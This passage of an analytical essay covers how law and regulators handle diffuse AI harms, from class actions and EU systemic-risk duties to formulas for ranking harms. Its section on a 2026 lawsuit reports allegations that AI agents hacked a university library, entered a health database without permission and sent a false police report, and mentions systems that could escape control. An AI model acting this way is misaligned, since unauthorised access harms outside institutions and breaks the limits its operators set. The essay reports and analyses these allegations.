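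### Small losses and class actions

The second imaginary chatbot wastes 21 minutes of each user's time a year. At $20 an hour, that is $7 per user, far less than the cost of a lawsuit, but $700 million across 100 million users. A class action lets one person sue for everyone in the same position, and the lawyers are paid out of the total. To certify a class that seeks damages, a federal judge must normally find that the questions its members share are more important than those that differ from one member to the next.

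Lawyers have already sued AI companies over harm spread over many people. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes a proposed class action in California that accuses OpenAI of training its models on sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 suit that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow AI development and alleges losses to paid subscribers. Subscribers who overpaid have a small but definite financial loss, so they may find it easier to establish standing than people who fear that the same companies will cause a catastrophe.

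Class members often still have to prove their individual losses. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant sought pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. An expert timed 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of about 18 minutes a day in one group of departments and 21 in another. The Supreme Court let more than 3,000 workers rely on these averages because each worker could have used the same evidence in an individual case.

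The ruling prevents a company from escaping liability simply because it kept no records. It might help users of the time-wasting chatbot if they all lost roughly the same amount of time. It wouldn't help the 400 families, because a 25% probability is too low for any of them to win an individual case, and joining the cases doesn't raise it. A company can often prevent a class action by putting an arbitration clause in its terms of use. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that states can't refuse to enforce such clauses merely because they block class proceedings.

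European data-protection law more readily compensates small and intangible losses. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the rules. In the *Österreichische Post* case (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from where they lived. One man felt offended by the party it assigned to him and claimed €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove that the breach caused damage, but that national courts can't require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

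Later that year, the same court ruled that a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse leaked data can itself be damage. Some of the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* might therefore have won in Europe if they had known about the false alerts and could prove that they were afraid. Germany's highest civil court went further in 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. It held that merely losing control of one's data is damage, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate compensation. If all of the roughly six million Germans in that dataset claimed this amount, the total would be about €600 million. Most people won't go to court for €100, so EU law lets approved consumer organizations sue on their behalf.

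These rules remove the threshold problem for personal data, but not for AI harms in general. Someone whose AI assistant slowly made them distrust their friends has no claim under Article 82 unless the company broke data-protection rules.

### When the state sues

A government can often sue without identifying an injured person. For example, it can sue for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Private citizens can normally bring such a claim only if their injury differs in kind from everyone else's.

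California cities and counties sued three companies for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier. An appeals court largely upheld the cities and counties' victory in 2017, although they had not shown which company's paint was in which house or which children it had poisoned. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, to pay for removing hazards. But Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. The court held that public nuisance doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product and feared that the doctrine would otherwise have no limit, which an AI company would also argue.

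Courts can impose penalties per violation without measuring harm. Under California's unfair competition law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a company made the same false safety claim to ten million Californians, and each occasion counted as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion. Judges choose the amount and usually stay far below the maximum. In 2022, an appeals court approved penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state had to prove that the company made deceptive statements but did not have to name the patients they misled.

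Such penalties depend on the number of violations, so they may bear little relation to the damage. A trivial false statement to ten million people can draw a larger penalty than a dangerous one to a thousand. The money also goes to the government rather than the victims.

States have also begun to sue AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and eight other states followed in October, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after this filing, until it had additional safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

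### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had lost the tire case 18 years earlier. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on that date, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. They also want an order preventing AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems on their own.

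Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers both past harms and the risk of a future catastrophe. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these institutions is a plaintiff. As evidence of the risk of catastrophe, the complaint cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly," and Anthropic's own statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

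A 25% chance of disaster is far higher than NRDC's 1 in 129,000, but the plaintiffs don't have to rely on it for standing. California's statute instead requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property." According to the complaint, as reported by EconoTimes, Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spends money to counter a practice that threatens its mission. A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and the court held that staff time has economic value. The mission must be genuine and must already have existed, and the costs of preparing the lawsuit don't count. The loss can be as small as an "identifiable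 trifle."

Federal courts are much less receptive to this argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. California courts decide for themselves who may sue under a state statute. But the voters who amended the statute in 2004 declared that they wanted to limit it to plaintiffs with an injury under federal standards, so the companies could ask California's courts to reconsider. The companies could also question whose conduct made Irreplaceable reassign its staff. If Irreplaceable was responding to AI risk in general, it may have difficulty showing that a particular practice at Meta or Google caused it to lose money.

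California's rule lets a court consider a danger to everyone if one organization has moved a few employees to other work. This is a strange basis for a case about human extinction, because the injury that lets the plaintiffs sue has almost nothing to do with the harm they fear. But without some such rule, a court might not hear a case about a catastrophic risk until after the catastrophe has happened.

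The groups also do not have to prove who caused a particular death. Private plaintiffs under this law can seek an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. The groups' difficulty is showing that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five practices: AI systems that improve themselves, work toward artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack outsiders or that can escape control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

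The hacking claims may be the easiest to connect to an existing law, but computer-crime laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and the companies can reply that no employee ordered the break-ins. No California statute forbids building a more capable model. The plaintiffs can still argue that the practice is unfair, but a judge may think legislators should decide whether to freeze an industry. A judge who granted the injunction would also have to decide what "more capable" means for systems that improve at some tasks and get worse at others.

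Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant by November 13.

### Harms that belong to nobody in particular

All these procedures still need a person, a group or a government that claims an injury or a violation. Smuha's distinction between individual, collective and societal harm shows where they fall short. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people. A man it wrongly identifies suffers individual harm. Dark-skinned people as a group suffer collective harm, which is made up of the harms to the group's members. If people come to expect unequal treatment from the police, society is harmed too, because even people the system would never misidentify have an interest in equality before the law.

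The wrongly identified man can sue, and others like him may be able to join him. But if he accepts a settlement, his case ends whether or not the police change the system. Other people may never learn that the system scanned them.

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies because it dealt with the same problem earlier. A polluted river harms the public even if no one can prove it made them ill. She proposes three mechanisms for AI. Public oversight would include mandatory impact assessments that citizens could comment on. Public monitoring would have independent bodies collect and publish information about AI's effects on society. Procedural rights would let people obtain information, take part in decisions and go to court without first proving individual harm. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, already grants such rights in environmental matters.

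Such a right made the difference in a 2024 climate case. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The European Court of Human Rights held that the four women were not affected severely enough to count as victims, but it let the association's complaint proceed and ruled in its favor. Under *Summers*, by contrast, an American environmental group can sue on behalf of its members only if at least one of them could have sued alone.

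A right to sue is little use if nobody has broken the law. Sweden's National Board of Trade examined this problem in a 2026 analysis of the cumulative effects of lawful AI. Suppose 20 employers each use a different lawful hiring tool, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, almost no qualified applicant will be rejected by all 20 employers. If the employers all switch to the same tool, 10% of qualified applicants may be rejected by all of them. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, so a regulator who inspects them one at a time will find no change.

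### Systemic-risk duties in the European Union

Two EU laws make companies look for harm to society as a whole. One, the Digital Services Act, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate, public health, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide yearly revenue, even if no injured user has complained.

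After Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election in December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to elections. No voter could have proved that TikTok changed the result, but the Commission didn't need that proof to examine how the company had assessed and limited the risk of manipulation.

The AI Act imposes comparable duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole." But the code of practice for these developers concentrates on weapons of mass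 destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the hiring tool in the example would fit none of these four risks.

It can be unclear whether the AI Act covers even a concrete incident. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, and legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies.

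### Is societal harm too vague to enforce?

Critics can object that nobody knows what healthy public debate looks like, so nobody can tell when a company has damaged it. A factory can check the mercury in its waste water against a legal limit, but a company that has to protect "civic discourse" can't know in advance what would break the rule. One official might see damage where another sees vigorous argument. A government could also use such a vague duty to press companies to suppress its opponents' speech. That danger is greatest just before an election, which is also when public debate most needs protection.

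The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act fits this criticism. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million over misleading blue check marks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers seeking data. All three failings are fairly easy to verify, and the Commission didn't have to measure how much any of them damaged public debate.

Legislators wanted clean rivers before scientists could say how much of each pollutant was safe, and the numerical limits in environmental law came partly from the monitoring that early laws required. Regulators could similarly begin with AI harms they can count. In an election, for example, they could measure how often a chatbot gives the wrong voting date, or whether it gives supporters of different parties different information about how to vote. These measures wouldn't capture everything that matters,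 but a company could check them before releasing a model, and they don't require an official to judge anyone's opinions.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a general ban on harming democracy than against duties to test, disclose and admit outside researchers. A court can easily check whether a company carried out an assessment. But a company can file a long assessment and change nothing. To prevent this, the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. To enforce that requirement, the Commission has to decide how much risk to an election a platform may leave in place.

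## How the scoring rule changes the ranking of harms

A regulator who can't deal with every AI harm at once has to rank them, and the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Suppose four harms threaten a population of 100 million over the next year, and the regulator can prevent only one.

| Harm | Expected deaths, or equivalent | Strongest claim of any one person | Worst realistic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
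| A. One named person will certainly die | 1 | Certain death | 1 death |
| B. Everyone runs a one-in-a-million risk of death | 100 | 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death | About 130 deaths |
| C. 50 million people each lose 42 minutes | 50 | Loss of a millionth of a life | No deaths |
| D. There is a 0.1% chance that a million people die | 1,000 | 1-in-100,000 risk of death | 1 million deaths |

B is the invented chatbot's yearly toll. The figures rest on these assumptions:

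- Preventing any of the harms costs the same, and the probabilities are known.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the victim's age.
- A life lasts 80 years, or about 42 million minutes, and wasting a minute is as bad as losing a minute of life. C therefore adds up to 50 lives.
- In B, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's.
- In D, the catastrophe would kill a random 1% of the population, so each person's risk is 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000.

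Each scoring rule needs a further assumption or two:

| Rule | Order | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Count past incidents | A only | A database has accepted a report about A, and nobody has traced a death in B |
| Expected harm | D, B, C, A | None |
| Strongest individual claim, discounted by risk | A, D, B, C | A tie goes to the harm that can kill |
| Partial aggregation | D, B, A (C doesn't count) | Even a tiny risk of death counts, in proportion to its probability |
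| Severity first | D, B, A, C | Severity means deaths in the worst realistic outcome, and probability only breaks ties |

The order of B and C changes easily. A one-in-a-million risk of losing a whole life and the certain loss of a millionth of a life are equally strong claims, so only the tie-break puts B ahead under the individual-claim rule. If we count years instead of deaths, and each death takes away 40 years, the total number of years lost is the same in B and C. But each person in B has an expected loss of only 21 minutes, so C has the stronger individual claims. If wasting a minute is only a tenth as bad as losing a minute of life, however, C is equivalent to five deaths and ranks well below B.

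Partial aggregation and the severity-first rule agree here only because D is likely enough. If its probability fell from 0.1% to one in a million, D would have one expected death, and partial aggregation would put B first, while the severity-first rule would still put D first.

### Weighting how risk is spread

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023) try to adjust expected harm so that it fits people's judgments better. They start by measuring harm as a shortfall from a default, the level of well-being a person could expect. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is better. If the patient has long been accustomed to the drug and the default is half health, the drug does no harm and surgery an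 expected harm of 0.05, so the drug is better, although the medical facts are the same.

The formula then replaces each probability p with a weighted probability w(p):

Weighted harm = w(p₁) × h₁ + w(p₂) × h₂ + …

Here h is the harm in each possible outcome. In an example from the paper, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Arriving late is a harm of 0.1 and dying is a harm of about a million:

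Speed limit: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

Slower: 1/2,000,000 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 = 0.6

The slower car has the lower expected harm, but in the example most people want the faster one. If they treat such small probabilities as zero, they score the faster car's harm as 0 and the slower car's as 0.1.

People can also exaggerate small probabilities. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, use a standard formula for this:

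w(p) = e^(−β(−ln p)^α)

The numbers α and β set how strongly people distort probabilities. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 1 for a case in which exactly one of 100 people will suffer a harm.

| Who runs the risk | Risk for each | Expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 people | 50% | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 people | 33% | 1 | 1.05 |
| All 100 people | 1% | 1 | 11.7 |

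Tossing a coin between two people looks least bad, because nobody is certain to suffer and the other 98 people face no risk. Heidari and colleagues see a similar pattern in the rules for an American military draft. Men used to be liable from 18 to 26 without knowing when they might be called up. Later rules put 20-year-olds first, which concentrated the risk without changing how many men the army needed. The paper offers this as an explanation of why some policies appeal to people, but does not recommend those policies.

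Scoring large populations this way would be a mistake, because the scores can change even when nobody's actual danger does. With the same α and β, B scores as 2.4 million deaths rather than 100, and D as 3.4 million rather than 1,000. If people instead ignore small probabilities, B and D both score zero and C ranks first.

Beckers and colleagues accept that people exaggerate some small risks and ignore others, and use this to answer Norcross's argument that one death is better than five million headaches. The argument connects the two through a tiny risk of dying, which comes from poisonous gas in one comparison and from driving to a pharmacy in the other. People exaggerate the danger of the gas and ignore the danger of the drive, so the two comparisons can't be combined to rank the death against the headaches. This explains people's judgments better than it justifies them, because either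 risk would kill five people on average. Beckers and colleagues suspect the difference is partly reasonable, because people value being free to drive and gain nothing from living near poisonous gas.

The method also adds a fixed penalty when a listed group bears much more harm on average than the population as a whole. The list could include every set of up to five people, so the victim in A would count as a listed group. A penalty of 2,000 would raise A's score from 1 to 2,001 and put it ahead of D, while a penalty of 500 would put it between D and B. The formula can therefore favor identified victims to any degree, depending on the penalty someone chooses.

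### Gini indices of harm

*AI Harmonics* needs no probabilities, because it ranks types of harm from incident reports. Its index adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. The researchers used 816 expert annotations from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and put nine groups of affected people in order of severity. Artists and content creators have rank 1, workers 5, vulnerable groups 7 and the general public 9. The paper defines the index as the area under a curve, which works out as

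Index = (average rank of those harmed − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scores 0.73, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

The rank depends only on which group is harmed, so a worker's death gets a 5 and a nuisance to the general public gets a 9. The paper calls this order illustrative and lets users choose another. Physical harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order. The researchers report that the results are stable, but they tested this with at most five random swaps in the order.

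A follow-up paper, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), uses 1,498 incidents and their severity ratings from MIT's tracker. When the paper applies the older index to direct harms, malicious content ranks first and environmental harm last. Its new index, which combines direct, indirect and inferred harms, ranks environmental harm first (0.461) and malicious content last (0.359).

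The reversal happens because the new index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over five levels of severity, regardless of which level most of them fall in. By the paper's formula, a type of harm would score 0.462 if every incident had the lowest rating, and the same if every incident had the highest. Environmental harm comes first because almost all of its incidents have the lowest rating. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not in itself mean a harm is more severe, more common or more important. They still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention, but environmental harm's score is not a reason to give it more.

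### Harms that nobody reported

Neither index can make up for missing reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half of the cases that reach each stage pass it, only 1.6% enter the database. If no case passes one of the stages, the database contains nothing whether the true number is zero or a million, and no formula applied to its contents can distinguish the two.

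Uneven reporting also distorts the data on harms that do enter the database. Suppose an AI system harms 900 vulnerable people and 100 businesses, and 1% of the people and 50% of the businesses report it. The database then has 9 reports from vulnerable people and 50 from businesses. Businesses have rank 3 in *AI Harmonics*, and the index falls from 0.68 to 0.35.

*AI Harmonics* tests the effect of missing data by deleting up to 80% of the annotations at random, and finds that the highest- and lowest-ranked categories stay the same. But real gaps in the data are not random. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a separate event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that databases overrepresent incidents from large, English-speaking companies.

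The number of recorded cases can be far lower than the estimated number of times a chatbot failed in the same way. For the United States, Mengesha and colleagues found two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025 in the AI Incident Database in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimate that this happened in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates are probably too high, because they apply OpenAI's failure rates for deliberately difficult conversations to all conversations on the subject. Many of these conversations may also have done no lasting harm.

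Even with good estimates, the ranking depends on whether one counts total harm or harm per use. By the same estimates, the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33% between the two years, but their number rose by two thirds because far more people used chatbots.

### Severity before probability

A regulator that relies on expected harm can overlook an unlikely disaster. If it acts only on harms with at least ten expected deaths a year, it will ignore a 1-in-200,000 annual chance of a million deaths, which amounts to five expected deaths a year. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot and argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly avoids it by considering severity first.

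The Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, but Gasiola and colleagues infer from what it regulates that severity comes first. With some exceptions, the Act forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places, and nobody has to show how often this would hurt someone. Its list of high-risk uses likewise covers only uses that could seriously affect people. Probability comes in afterwards, through the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.

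The evidence for this reading is mixed. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues treat this harm requirement as a secondary check, but it could also mean that the Act has no single order. Purpose matters too, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

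Screening by severity saves effort, because the regulator needs probabilities only for the worst harms. But it can miss minor harms that affect many people. C costs each person only 42 minutes, so it would fail the screen before anyone counted the 50 million people who suffer it. The result also depends on how the regulator defines severity. If it means the worst thing that can happen to one person, A, B and D are equally severe, because each can kill. The regulator then has to rank them by probability, and D comes last because there is a 99.9% chance that it kills nobody.

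### Grades for rights without a price

A regulator comparing the severity of harms may have to weigh a wrongful arrest against a leaked medical record. Courts sometimes assign such harms a monetary value, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But nobody has a comparable amount for harm to free expression or the rule of law.

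Gasiola and colleagues suggest an ordinal scale, which ranks harms, for example as low, medium or high, without measuring the distance between them. Judges already provide part of this ranking when they decide that one right outweighs another. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes a general ranking of rights as hard to defend, but a ranking for one situation as less controversial. In its example, public health comes before privacy when developers quickly train an AI system on patients' data without consent during a lethal pandemic.

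Ordinal grades don't support arithmetic. Suppose one system does medium harm to two rights, while another does low harm to one right and high harm to the other. The average grade depends on the numbers that stand for the grades:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Medium and medium | Low and high |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 9 | 5.5 |

All three sets of numbers follow the same order, but which system is worse depends on which set we use. *AI Harmonics* has the same problem. It uses ranks to avoid choosing severity values, but averaging the ranks treats every step between groups as equal.

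It is safer to grade only the things that can't be counted. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) assesses four things separately: how serious the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether anyone can put it right, and how likely it is. The number of people and the likelihood can often be given as numbers instead of grades.

### A report with five lines

A company or regulator could report different kinds of harm on separate lines instead of giving one total. The format below combines the methods above and is not an existing standard. The example uses invented ranges and assumes that A, B, C and D all come from one chatbot, which also gives some voters the wrong election date.

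| Line | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Documented cases and the evidence of cause | 1 person, with a saved conversation |
| Estimated victims | Best estimate, range, exposure and method | 100 deaths a year (40 to 250) among 100 million users |
| Small losses | Number of people, typical loss, and how many lose far more | 50 million people lose 42 minutes each; no larger losses found |
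| Catastrophe scenarios | Deaths in each scenario and a range of probabilities | 1 million deaths, with a probability of 0.01% to 1% a year |
| Institutional damage | The institution, a grade and something measurable | Elections: medium; 2% of answers give the wrong date |

Each line also needs a note on the quality of its evidence. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish direct measurements, estimates pieced together from partial sources, ranges given by experts, and cases where nobody should give an estimate. They put a case in the last group if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, so the catastrophe line still narrowly qualifies for an estimate. Where there is no estimate, the entry should read "no estimate", not zero. The report should also specify whether the estimated victims include the known ones, or readers may count the same people twice.

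Refusing to give a total has drawbacks. A regulator with one budget still has to choose, and without stated weights it may choose inconsistently. It might spend $20 million to save one known user in March, then refuse in June to spend the same amount on a safeguard that would prevent ten deaths. A company can also publicize whichever figure has improved and keep quiet about the others.

Requiring a single total has a different drawback, because the least certain number can dominate it. A, B, C and D add up to the equivalent of 1,151 deaths, but varying D alone across its range in the table moves the total from 251 to 10,151. Fixing the flaw behind B would save about 100 people a year and lower the total of 1,151 by less than 9%. Revising the probability of D from 0.1% to 0.08% would lower it by about twice as much without protecting anyone. The damage to elections is either left out of the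 total or converted into deaths at an arbitrary rate.

A regulator could publish all five lines, state the weights it used for a particular decision, and check whether other reasonable weights would change that decision. The choice between B and D depends mostly on evidence, because expected harm, individual claims and partial aggregation all put D first if its probability is above 0.01%, and B first if it is lower. Better evidence may not help with the choice between A and D. Even if the catastrophe were certain, each person would have only a 1% risk of being among the million victims, so someone who compares individual claims would still save the one named person.
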